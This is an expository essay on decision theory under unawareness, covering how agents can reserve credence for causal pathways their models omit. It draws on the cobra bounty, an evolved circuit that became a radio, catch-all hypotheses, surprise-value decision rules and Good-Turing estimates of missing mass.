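# Reserving credence for causal pathways an agent has not modelled

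## How an agent's causal model can leave out its own effects

In decision theory, an agent chooses by predicting the results of each possible action and comparing them. It makes these predictions using a causal model, which is always simpler than the world. Most omissions from the model are harmless, but sometimes it lacks a route by which the agent's own action affects something the agent cares about. Such a route is an *unmodelled pathway*, and it can lead the agent to choose badly even when its reasoning contains no mistakes.

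An agent may know that its list of possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing, which economists call *awareness of unawareness*. Such an agent might reserve part of its credence (its degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) for effects that none of its models describe. This is difficult because the agent has to choose a probability for effects it cannot describe, and then let that probability change what it does.

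### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables and a set of equations for how some of them depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob can be set from 0 to 3, and three other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the gas is connected, whether the igniter is pressed, and whether there is meat on the grill. The gas level equals the knob setting times the gas-connected variable, the flame equals the gas level times the igniter variable, and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat variable. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

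The same model can be drawn as a graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs into it from every variable in its equation. A chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the one from knob to gas level to flame to meat, is a directed path, or pathway.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside the model. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, which fixes the flame at 1 regardless of the knob and igniter settings. To work out the result, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leave the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes spread only forward along the arrows.

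This is different from seeing a low flame, which would be some evidence that the knob is low. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) distinguishes the two in the usual notation, where P(Z | Y = y) is the probability of Z on observing that Y has the value y, and P(Z | do(Y = y)) is the probability of Z when someone sets Y to y. An agent deciding what to do needs the second probability, because its actions are interventions.

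The grill model omits oxygen, although the fuel can't burn without it. By convention, variables outside the model stay fixed at values that make its equations correct. This assumption is reasonable when the cook turns a knob. But moving the grill into a sealed shed would itself change the oxygen supply, and the model would not show that change.

### Arrows, intermediate variables and outcomes

The simplest omission is a missing arrow between two variables that the agent knows. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) gives the example of cancer and Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Both were familiar, but a link between them was discovered only after the war.

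In these economists' framework, a "state" of the world specifies which consequence every act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. Someone who thinks the first act cannot have the second consequence gives probability zero to two of the four. When that person discovers the link, those two states become possible, but there are still four states in total.

A missing outcome is a different kind of gap. Nobody had a variable for HIV/AIDS before the early 1980s, or for mad cow disease before the late 1980s. Adding a third consequence to the small example raises the number of states from four to nine. The agent had no opinion about the five extra states, not even that they were impossible, and no view of how bad they would be. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2012), whose theory Chakravarty and colleagues extend, makes the same distinction between new consequences,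 which expand the agent's universe, and new links, which turn events the agent had ruled out into possible ones.

A model can also lack an intermediate variable, and often this does not matter. Whether one variable is a "direct" cause of another depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller removes the gas level from the grill model and makes the flame depend directly on the connection, the knob and the igniter, every prediction about turning the knob stays the same. The omission matters when the action has a second effect through the missing variable that the remaining arrows do not include.

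A wrong causal graph, fitted to data, can still get the effects of an agent's action right. Ambuehl and colleagues report an exact condition, proved by the economist Ran Spiegler in 2016, for this to hold whatever the true process is. In the agent's graph, or in some graph that implies the same pattern of statistical independence, the action and all the variables the agent's utility depends on must be directly connected to one another, and none of them may have a cause outside the group. The agent must also act before observing anything. This condition is demanding, because an agent fails it by leaving out the arrow between its action and even one of the things it values.

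These omissions differ from ordinary uncertainty. A cook who does not know whether the gas is connected has a variable for it and can spread probability over its two values. In *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), an agent can be uncertain about the context, meaning the values of variables that the model takes as given, and about which of several causal models is true. In both cases the agent can list the possibilities and use evidence to shift probability among them. With an omission, the correct possibility is either missing from the list or has zero probability.

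A causal graph that omits a factor does not show whether the agent dismissed the factor or never thought of it. Snider and Franke, in *Modeling uncertainty, unawareness, and underspecification among Structural Causal Models*, consider a graph with an arrow from A to C and no B, which fits both cases equally well. They imagine people hearing that Charlie will be upset if Alex buys a turtle. One listener asks whether Charlie would be jealous. Another just says "Oh, okay", unaware that there might be a further factor to ask about. For decision-making, perhaps the most awkward feature of unawareness is that an agent cannot test an arrow it has never thought of, as it could if it merely doubted the arrow.

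### The cobra bounty

Halpern and colleagues work through an example based on a story set in colonial India. A Governor wants fewer cobras and offers a bounty for dead ones. Local people hunt cobras for the money, as he expected, but they also start breeding them, and many of the captive snakes escape.

In the example the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. The true equation is

population = 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding,

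where hunting and breeding are each 1 if there is a bounty and 0 if there is not. The Governor's equation stops after the hunting term. His utility is minus twice the population, minus a further 1 if he has to pay hunters.

| Choice and model | Hunting | Breeding | Snake population | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty, either model | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty, Governor's model | 1 | absent | 0 | −1 |
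| Bounty, true model | 1 | 1 | 2 | −5 |

The Governor expects −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he offers it, but the result is −5. His arithmetic is right, and so is the pathway he has in mind, from bounty to hunting to fewer snakes. All the damage comes through the path from bounty to breeding to more snakes, which he misses because his model leaves out the intermediate variable, breeding.

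Suppose the Governor had given probability p to the true model and the rest to his own. The bounty would then have had an expected utility of −1 − 4p, which falls below −2 only when p exceeds one quarter, so a token 1 or 2 per cent would not have changed his decision. He also could not have done this calculation, because computing the −5 requires a description of breeding, which he did not have.

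### Why evidence may not repair the model

One might expect the Governor to learn from the result. Under the standard rule for learning he cannot. Bayes' rule sets the new probability of a hypothesis H, after evidence E, at

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) is zero, the product is zero, however well H explains the evidence. Surprising evidence can greatly raise credence in a hypothesis, but not if that credence "is zero to begin with" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*).

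*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates this effect with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. The probability of that result is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If she starts from even odds, she ends up more than three million times as confident that the kitchen is careless as that it is careful.

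Yet 0.00032 is itself so small that a sensible inspector would start to doubt her test strips. If the strips are contaminated, five positives are certain. Had she given contamination a prior probability of 1 per cent, the five results would have raised it to about 98 per cent. Because she had not thought of it, its probability in the formal model starts at zero and stays there, and the calculation leaves her almost certain of a false conclusion.

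The textbook precaution is Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths. An agent can apply it to individual hypotheses only if it has thought of them.

Halpern and colleagues explain the Governor's recovery with a *conditional probability system*, which specifies in advance what an agent will believe after any event, including events to which it now gives probability zero. When the snakes multiply, the Governor drops his model, adopts the true one and withdraws the bounty. He recovers because the example supplies the true model as his fallback. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the system describes how the agent will in fact react, which the agent need not foresee. A modeller can use it to represent a change of mind, but it does not help an agent work out where the better model will come from.

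The same paper describes a tribe that, unlike the Governor, is never surprised by the outcome. The tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise because it is certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. It expects a utility of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. The sun would rise either way, but the tribe performs the ritual every morning, so its prediction always proves correct. Skipping the ritual once would refute the belief, but because the tribe is certain of its model, it expects to learn nothing from skipping and sees no reason to try.

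Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the action is the best one given the agent's beliefs, and what the agent then observes doesn't change those beliefs. They prove that in a world without chance an agent always ends up in a steady state, provided that the truth is among the models it could come to hold (an assumption called *realisability*). This is because every change of belief eliminates at least one model, and there are finitely many of them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's final beliefs are true.

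The tribe's causal model contains a false arrow from ritual to sunrise. A missing arrow can go uncorrected in the same way. A household that has always burned coal indoors may think coughing is normal because its members have never spent a winter without the smoke.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent is not even guaranteed to settle down. In the paper's third example, an agent repeatedly chooses between right and left, and each choice yields a reward of 1 or nothing. The agent considers two models. In one, right is rewarded 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent; in the other, the figures are swapped. In fact, each is rewarded 50 per cent of the time.

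Suppose the agent favours the first model and keeps choosing right. Each success shifts the odds 3 to 2 in favour of that model, and each failure shifts them 2 to 1 against it. Successes and failures are equally common, so a typical pair of results shifts the odds 4 to 3 towards the other model. Eventually the agent switches to left, where the same thing happens in reverse, and it goes on switching forever. Every result is possible under both models, so the agent never gets the kind of shock that made the Governor reconsider. The switching does no harm here, because both choices are in fact equally good. But the example shows that an agent can have unlimited data and still never abandon a set of wrong models.

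Ambuehl and colleagues describe a related trap, which Spiegler named Dieter's Dilemma. A food supplement hides a harmless symptom of a disease but doesn't affect the disease itself. The dieter believes that the symptom causes the disease. While she skips the supplement, she sees the symptom and disease occur together, so the supplement seems worth taking. Once she takes it all the time, that correlation disappears from her data and the supplement seems useless. She ends up taking it some of the time, which produces data that make this seem reasonable. She could discover her mistake by checking directly whether people who take the supplement have less of the disease, but under her causal model she has no reason to, and Spiegler's analysis assumes that she never does.

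### The oscillator that was a radio

The Governor and the tribe are invented examples, in which the writers could choose what was missing. Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution*, reports a real case. Layzell had built a board with programmable switches that let a computer connect ten transistors in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure that keeps and recombines the best-scoring designs, tested circuits on the physical board. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second.

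Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation failed. Layzell therefore also rewarded the size of the output signal, even if it was noise, to give the search a starting point. Ten of 20 runs then produced true oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably; their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which held steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The printed tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial. This is an inference from how the circuits behaved, but some evidence supports it. Such a radio needs an extremely high input resistance, and many of the non-oscillating circuits showed a sign of this: their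 output voltage rose when a person brought a hand near.

Layzell rewarded signal size as a step towards oscillation. The reward also had an effect along a path he had not planned for, through radio waves in the air of the room. An electronic engineer, if asked, would have said at once that a strip of metal can pick up radio waves, but that knowledge played no part in the design of the scoring rule.

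Two other incidents fit the definition of an unmodelled pathway even more closely, because in each an ordinary action had an effect that nobody expected. Some of the true oscillators stopped when someone unplugged the soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering of the mains. In earlier experiments, the supposedly passive act of measuring certain circuits helped make them run. They worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because it gave the current a route to ground.

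Bird and Layzell think it practically impossible for a simulation to have exposed these effects in advance, since a simulation contains only the interactions that someone has written into it. When they simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. An agent that tests its plans inside its own causal model has the same limitation, because any pathway missing from the model will be missing from every test.

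An agent that accepts all this must decide how much probability to reserve for effects outside its models, and whether to reserve more for some actions than for others. It must also assign a value to such an effect before it knows whether the effect will be a gain or a loss. The Governor's turned out to be a loss, but an unknown effect can also be a gain. Halpern and colleagues sketch an agent that uses both numbers when choosing what to do. Acting on these numbers is still difficult, because every available action, including doing nothing, may have effects that the agent has left out.

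## Giving each action its own probability of surprise

An agent that suspects a gap in its causal models can express this as a hypothesis about a particular action: "this action changes something I care about by a route in none of my models." This hypothesis is a *catch-all*, because it covers everything the agent has not listed. Philosophers of science usually apply catch-alls to theories, and use one ("the truth is some theory nobody has thought of") for a whole subject. For effects, the agent needs a separate catch-all for each action. The Governor planning a bounty on cobras could think the catch-all likely for the bounty and unlikely for leaving the snakes alone.

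### What the catch-all leaves blank

To act on a catch-all, an agent needs a probability for it and a value for what follows if it is true. To learn about it, the agent also needs a *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence given that the catch-all is true. An ordinary hypothesis helps the agent estimate all three. If the Governor considers that people might breed snakes for the money, he can estimate how many snakes to expect, and from that what he would see and how bad it would be. The catch-all "something I have not thought of will happen" gives him no basis for these estimates.

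The likelihood is the easiest of these to overlook. If C is the catch-all, E the evidence, and H₁, H₂ and so on the listed hypotheses, Bayes' rule becomes

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + sum of P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ)].

Suppose an agent gives 90 per cent credence to its one causal model and 10 per cent to the catch-all, and then sees a result that was 20 per cent likely under the model. If the result was equally likely under the catch-all, credence in the catch-all stays at 10 per cent. If it was 90 per cent likely under the catch-all, that credence rises to 33 per cent, and if it was 2 per cent likely, the credence falls to about 1 per cent. Defining the catch-all as "none of my models" doesn't determine which likelihood is right. The exact likelihood stops mattering only when every listed model rules the result out, because credence in the catch-all then rises to 1 for any likelihood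 above zero.

Many philosophers have concluded that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all hypothesis. Chloé de Canson reconstructs their argument in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and traces it to Wesley Salmon's work in 1990. On this argument, people set the probability of a hypothesis by judging how well it fits the evidence. They cannot do that without knowing the hypothesis's content, and a catch-all has no specific content.

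De Canson replies that a person can know a good deal about a hypothesis without knowing its content. She imagines someone who receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may think it highly probable that the true theory is one nobody has written down yet. Conversely, the recipient may know exactly what novels and poems are but have no idea which the giver would buy.

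These examples show that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability. They give less help in assigning it a value, since knowing the friend's tastes does not tell the recipient whether the book will be any good. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, defends Wenmackers and Romeijn's more cautious policy of keeping the catch-all but leaving its probability and likelihood indefinite. That works for comparing two listed theories, because the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on the catch-all. But a decision-maker usually needs more than this ratio. The Governor cannot weigh the bounty against an unknown effect of indefinite probability, except in the special case where the effect does not affect the comparison.

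### When a missing possibility comes to light

Philosophers use the term *awareness growth* for considering a possibility for the first time, and they disagree about whether a catch-all is the right way to represent it. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of a tenant wondering whether to buy a flat. She has considered that her landlord might raise the rent or leave it unchanged, and then realises that he might sell.

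Steele and Stefánsson accept a *subjective catch-all*, which stands for whatever an agent suspects she has left out, so an agent with no such suspicion does not have one. They reject a broader catch-all for "all the other ways the world might be", which the tenant would always have had and which would have included the sale. To have a credence in everything outside her list, she would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities.

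De Canson thinks the larger catch-all is unavoidable. On the standard Bayesian view, someone with a credence in "it is a novel or poetry" must also have a credence in its negation, which is the catch-all. When the recipient of the book first thinks of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". On this account, awareness growth only subdivides existing possibilities.

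The dispute makes little practical difference for an agent that already suspects its models are incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson agree that such an agent divides up its subjective catch-all when it discovers something. The two sides differ over agents that never had the suspicion, and those agents would not reserve credence anyway.

A more practical question is what a discovery should do to the agent's other probabilities. *Reverse Bayesianism*, a principle that Karni and Vierø introduced, preserves their ratios. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that the agent already took seriously, P is its old probability function and P⁺ its new one, then

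P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

If the tenant thought noisy neighbours twice as likely as quiet ones, she should still think so after realising that the landlord might sell.

Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample. You see your partner, who is supposedly working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You had already considered both an affair and a warm friendship, but you now find an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, because the new possibility changes what the old evidence supports.

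Missing pathways can easily have the same effect. Suppose the Governor sees hundreds of dead cobras coming in and infers that the wild population is falling rather than holding steady. Once he realises that people might be breeding cobras, the dead ones no longer favour either hypothesis. So an agent that reserves some probability for unmodelled effects cannot assume that its listed models will keep the same relative probabilities when it discovers such an effect.

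### The rule and its symbols

Halpern and colleagues build the suspicion of a gap into a rule for choosing. They give the agent two extra quantities. The *surprise probability* ξ(a) (the Greek letter xi) is the agent's probability that action a will have a result none of its models can explain. The *surprise value* v* is the value it assigns in advance to meeting such a result. The value of an action is then

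V(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × m(a).

Here m(a) is the modelled value of the action. For a single choice, this is ordinary expected utility, the sum of the action's utilities under each model and context, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that will choose again also adds the value of its best action next time, multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The surprise value v* covers the future too, so it is a guess at how things will go from the moment the agent has to abandon its models.

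The function τ revises the surprise probabilities after each observation, serving the role that a likelihood serves for an ordinary hypothesis. As printed, the formula applies τ to the observation that the true model would produce, which the agent cannot know. An agent using the rule would have to substitute the observations that its own models predict.

Halpern and colleagues put no conditions on how τ works, and it is not obvious whether a discovery should make an agent expect more surprises or fewer. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) allow the total probability of undescribed possibilities to fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery, while reverse Bayesianism still governs the described ones. As explorers charted the Earth, fewer regions remained to find, but when the structure of DNA was discovered, biologists learned that they were more ignorant than they had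 thought.

An action's probability of surprise can also differ from the probability that the action works through an unmodelled pathway. Coal smoke may harm a household for years without its members seeing anything they cannot explain. The agent that switches forever between right and left never sees a result that its models rule out, although both models are wrong. An inexplicable event may also have nothing to do with the agent's action. An agent worried about hidden harm therefore has to interpret ξ(a) more broadly than Halpern and colleagues define it, as the probability that the action has an important effect its models omit, whether or not the agent would notice it.

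### Why a uniform reserve changes no single choice

Suppose the agent gives every action the same surprise probability ξ, and v* is also the same for all of them. For any two actions a and b,

V(a) − V(b) = [ξv* + (1 − ξ)m(a)] − [ξv* + (1 − ξ)m(b)] = (1 − ξ) × [m(a) − m(b)].

The surprise value cancels out. The factor 1 − ξ is positive unless the agent is certain of a surprise, so the action with the higher modelled value still ranks first. General humility about one's models therefore gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The Governor would still offer the bounty even if he were 90 per cent sure that something inexplicable and terrible would follow whatever he did.

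When surprise probabilities differ, it helps to rewrite the rule as

V(a) = v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × [m(a) − v*].

The agent should choose the action for which the product on the right is largest. A greater chance of surprise counts against an action if v* is lower than the action's modelled value, and in its favour if v* is higher.

Halpern and colleagues mostly have in mind the favourable case, in which the agent learns something from a surprise. They remark that an action with a poor modelled payoff and a high chance of novelty becomes attractive only when better modelled actions are unavailable. Whether that is true depends on v*, the value assigned to a surprise. For example, a safe action might be worth 5 with no chance of surprise, while a novel action has a modelled value of 2. If v* is 5 or less, the novel action can never have the higher expected value. If v* is 20, it does whenever its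 probability of surprise exceeds one sixth, even though the safe action is available.

A uniform reserve cancels out of a single choice, but it can matter in a series of choices. The agent's plans stop applying after a surprise, so a constant ξ makes the agent less patient. It discounts the modelled future by δ(1 − ξ) instead of δ. Suppose the agent can give up 10 now to gain 1 in every later period. With δ = 0.95, the later gains are worth 19, and the agent should accept. With a 10 per cent chance of surprise in every period, whatever the agent does, the effective discount factor falls to 0.855 and the gains are worth only about 5.9. The agent should now refuse, because it expects its models to fail before the gains make up for the initial loss.

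### The bounty again

The rule lets the Governor do a calculation he could not do when he had to describe breeding to reach the figure of −5. His model gives the bounty a value of −1 and no bounty a value of −2. This example uses −5 for v*, the utility he actually ends up with.

If only the bounty can surprise him, its value is −1 − 4ξ, and he should offer it as long as ξ is below one quarter, the same threshold as for his credence in the true model. Now let inaction surprise him too, with probability q. Its value becomes −2 − 3q, and the bounty is worth offering when

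ξ < (1 + 3q) / 4.

If q is 20 per cent, for instance, the Governor should offer the bounty unless its surprise probability is at least 40 per cent.

Suppose an unforeseen event will strike with probability q whatever the Governor does, and the bounty adds a surprise in a fraction e of the remaining cases. Then ξ = q + (1 − q)e, and the condition above reduces to e < 1/4. The shared risk q drops out, as it did with a uniform reserve, so the Governor only needs to estimate how often a bounty produces surprises that would not have happened without it.

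The answer also depends heavily on v*. The table shows the surprise probability at which the bounty stops being worthwhile.

| Surprise value v* | Inaction never surprises | Inaction surprises 5% of the time | Inaction surprises 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 50% | 52.5% | 60% |
| −5 | 25% | 28.8% | 40% |
| −11 | 10% | 14.5% | 28% |
| −101 | 1% | 6.0% | 20.8% |

In the bottom row, the thresholds are close to the surprise probability of inaction. When a surprise would be bad enough, the modelled advantage of the bounty hardly matters, and the Governor should take whichever option is less likely to surprise him. When v* is −2 or higher and inaction cannot surprise him, the bounty is acceptable at any surprise probability below 1.

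### Whether the surprise value means anything

Economists usually treat a person's utilities as a summary of their choices. This makes v* look suspicious, because nobody can choose between an apple and an unspecified something. Karni and Vierø show how choices could still reveal v*.

Karni and Vierø imagine two drugs for the same complaint, each of which may succeed, fail, or have an abstract third consequence, x, defined as "none of the above". A state specifies what each drug would do, so there are nine states, and five of them include x. In those five, a promise to deliver x can be kept, because a new effect is a definite thing once somebody has discovered it. In the other four, the promise would be meaningless, because there is no unforeseen effect to deliver. They therefore let people choose among options, and lotteries over options, that deliver x only in the five states that include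 it.

They then impose seven axioms on these choices. The person ranks the options consistently. No option is so good or bad that the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing two options with the same third one does not reverse the preference between them. Only the chances of each consequence in each state matter, not how the lottery arranges them. Improving an option's payoff in one state improves the option, unless the person thinks that state impossible. The person prefers some options to others. Finally, the person's ranking of payoffs in any one of the five states does not depend on the payoffs in the other four.

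Anyone whose choices obey these axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with one definite probability for each state and one definite utility for x. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so failure can be set at 0 and success at 1. Once an unforeseen effect is known, a patient might be indifferent between certain failure and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of the effect. The effect's utility for her would then be −4.

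This theory also gives each drug a surprise probability, which is the total probability of the states in which that drug leads to x. It may be zero for an established drug but not for a new one. Suppose the old drug succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, while the new one succeeds 80 per cent of the time, fails 15 per cent and has an unforeseen effect 5 per cent. The new drug is then better unless the utility of the unforeseen effect is below −2.

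A patient might bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed and still take the old one. Karni and Vierø point out that this would make no sense if she thought success and failure were the only possible results, so an observer can infer that she thinks some other result is possible.

The axioms give v* a meaning but don't limit how high or low it can be. A patient with a value of −4 and one with a value of −400 can both satisfy all seven axioms. Karni and Vierø interpret the number as an attitude, such as fear of the unknown or excitement about it. If v* were only an attitude, the Governor's caution would be a matter of temperament.

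Steele and Stefánsson object to this interpretation. They consider a policy-maker deciding whether to use solar radiation management, a proposed technique for countering climate change. She prefers using it in every situation she can describe, but decides against it because of what she may have missed. Her low opinion of the unknown may rest on evidence, since the unforeseen results of major technological changes have often disrupted nature and society. In that case v* is partly a forecast, and evidence can show it to be wrong.

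Her refusal alone does not reveal the forecast. Suppose the technique is better by 2 units in the situations she can describe. If she gives situations she cannot describe a 10 per cent probability, her refusal implies that she expects the technique to be more than 18 units worse in them. If she gives them 1 per cent, it implies more than 198 units.

An agent can sometimes narrow down v* using what it already knows. The Governor was surprised by an increase in cobras, a result he could have described in advance, because he didn't know how the bounty could cause it. In Karni and Vierø's framework, "the bounty leads to two units of snakes" is therefore an ordinary state, and he could give it some probability without knowing how it might happen. If he pays the hunters and his prediction of zero snakes fails, the population must be 1 or 2, and his utility −3 or −5. His v* for the bounty must therefore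 lie between those figures, provided that the bounty affects nothing he cares about except snakes and money. He could not bound the value of a drug's unforeseen side effect in this way.

### Disliking what one does not understand

*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2018) studies agents who, like the Governor, can describe the possible payoffs but not everything that determines them. One example is an oil trader who also bets on horses. She believes the horse Mighty Monty will win if he has recovered from tendinitis and lose otherwise. She has no comparable understanding of the oil price, which could end up almost anywhere within a wide range whether or not there is war in the Middle East.

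The trader would rather receive $100 if Monty wins than if her oil investment does well. She would also rather receive $100 if Monty loses than if the investment does not do well. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences under ordinary expected utility, because the first implies that Monty's winning is more likely than the investment's success, and the second implies that it is less likely. She explains that she prefers bets she understands.

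Walker and Dietz accommodate her by having her evaluate an action in two steps. Within each state she can describe, she averages the payoffs she cannot explain, using a function φ that may penalise a spread of payoffs. She then transforms each average with a second function, u, and averages the results over the states. An agent is *ignorance averse* if it dislikes ordinary risk less than uncertainty it does not understand, and they prove that this is true exactly when u is convex (its graph curves upwards).

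For example, let φ be the square root and u the square, and suppose the agent has an even chance of getting $100 or nothing. If the outcome depends on states the agent understands, the gamble is worth $50. If it depends on factors outside the agent's understanding, the gamble is worth only $25, because the average of the square roots of 100 and 0 is 5, and 5 squared is 25.

An agent can use v* to imitate this behaviour, but it would misstate the reason for it. The trader could give both oil bets some probability of surprise and a surprise value of $0, which would lower the value of both, as she wants. But $0 cannot be the right forecast for both bets, because exactly one of them will pay $100 whatever happens to the oil price. She would be choosing $0 because she dislikes not understanding. An agent that uses one number for both its dislike and its forecast may keep avoiding an unfamiliar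 action even after the evidence shows that the action's surprises are harmless on average.

Ignorance aversion can also lose money. If the trader owned both oil bets and valued each separately at $25, she would sell them for $30 apiece, giving up a certain $100 for $60. Walker and Dietz think a preference for understood actions may still be justified. In their example, a policy-maker can reduce greenhouse gases in the atmosphere by replacing fossil-fuel power plants with renewables such as wind farms, or by pouring iron into the ocean to grow plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. If the two have the same expected net benefit but the ocean scheme has a wider spread of possible results, an ignorance-averse policy-maker will choose the renewables.

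### One surprise value for every action

Giving every action the same v* is simple, but it assumes that agents expect the same from all unknowns. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, criticises this feature of her earlier work with Karni. People may expect good surprises from introducing artificial intelligence into radiology and bad ones from introducing it into warfare. Unforeseen side effects can also be welcome, such as the one that led sildenafil's makers to sell it as Viagra.

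Her main example has two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. Someone expects any unknown effect of the first to be good and any unknown effect of the second to be bad, so they prefer the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will think the person prefers vaccination to no vaccination and also the reverse. The person may be mistaken about the vaccines, but the apparent contradiction comes from the observer's assumption that there is only one kind of unknown.

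Vierø replaces the single value with a function that can vary with both the action and the state. She also proposes a test in which two options have the same known consequence in every state except one, where both lead to something unknown. A person who prefers one option must expect different things from the two unknowns. The test cannot show how many kinds of unknown the person distinguishes, because an intermediate kind is always equivalent to some lottery between the best and the worst.

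The objection matters even without unusual beliefs about vaccines, as the bounty example shows. The Governor's model predicts zero snakes under the bounty, which is the best possible population, so any surprise about the population must be bad. If he thinks the two surprising outcomes are equally likely, his surprise value for the bounty is the average of −3 and −5, or −4. Without the bounty, he expects a population of 1. A surprise could then be a population of 0 or 2, with utilities of 0 and −4. Their average is −2, the same utility he expects from a population of 1.

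With these values, inaction is worth −2 however often it surprises him, and the bounty is worth −1 − 3ξ. He should drop the bounty once ξ exceeds one third, even if inaction is just as likely to surprise him. If both have a 40 per cent chance of surprise, the bounty is worth −2.2. A uniform surprise probability has changed the choice, which it could not do when v* was also uniform. An action that looks best because the agent's model predicts an unusually good result can fall further short of that prediction, and using the same v* for every action hides this.

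So the objection succeeds against a single v*, but a separate value for every action gives the agent too much freedom. If an action has any chance of a surprise, the agent can move it to any position in the ranking by choosing the right surprise value. It could then defend whatever it already wanted to do by claiming that the unknown effects of that action are probably good.

Giving each class of action its own probability of surprise would be a reasonable compromise. Walker and Dietz treat attitudes similarly in an extension of their theory, where the trader may be more comfortable with unexplained movements in oil than in technology shares, and then has the same attitude to all bets that depend on oil. An agent could similarly assign one probability of surprise to releasing new species and another to offering cash rewards. It would then have to use the same probability for rewards it favours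 and rewards it opposes, and it could check that probability against how earlier rewards turned out.

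## Estimating how often unmodelled effects occur

If the Governor puts a 10 per cent probability on his bounty having an effect he hasn't modelled, someone can fairly ask why he didn't choose 1 per cent, or 40. The obvious way to answer is to look at how earlier actions turned out. This can give a usable number for common actions with visible results, but it works much less well for rare disasters and for plans an agent picked because they looked unusually good.

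### What past discoveries support

Almost everyone has discovered possibilities they had never considered. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, argue that this is a reason to expect more such discoveries. In their formal model, an agent considers only some of the ways events could unfold, and it believes whatever is true in all the scenarios it considers. Because it is aware of everything in those scenarios, it can never conclude from them that it is unaware of something, so that belief has to come from outside the model.

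One proposal is that an agent can infer by induction that it is unaware of something. Under this proposal, past experience supports a claim if the agent believes the claim was once true and doesn't believe it was ever false. An agent that has made even one discovery knows that "there is something I am unaware of" was once true. It can never have found the claim to be false, since it had no way to check that nothing was missing. So its experience supports the claim.

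Other people's blind spots also give an agent evidence that it has blind spots of its own. In one of Grant and Quiggin's examples, only the buyer of a property has thought of an innovation that would raise its value, and only the owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower it. Each knows that the other is missing something, so each should suspect that they are missing something too.

A single discovery thirty years ago is enough to support this kind of induction, and no later experience can count against its conclusion. It also doesn't show how often gaps in a model matter. Grant and Quiggin recognise that experience can support the opposite conclusion. An agent that has always thought of every relevant possibility several moves before it arose may reasonably trust its models for a decision that will be over in fewer moves. They call this the Small World Principle and apply it whenever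 the rest of the problem is simple enough, but they don't specify how simple that is. To decide which induction fits a particular kind of action, an agent has to count how often it has been surprised when taking actions of that kind.

### Counting mechanisms that appear once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to do this during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the *missing mass*, which is the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared:

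missing mass ≈ kinds that have appeared exactly once / number of observations.

Suppose an agent has logged 200 interventions and worked out the mechanism behind each side effect. The interventions had no side effect in 160 cases. Seven mechanisms appeared four times each, and another 12 appeared once each. The estimated probability that the next intervention has a side effect through a new mechanism is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

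To see why, suppose we pick one of the 200 entries at random and look for its mechanism among the other 199. The mechanism will be missing only if the entry is one of the 12 one-offs, which happens 6 per cent of the time. The next intervention is in almost the same position as that entry.

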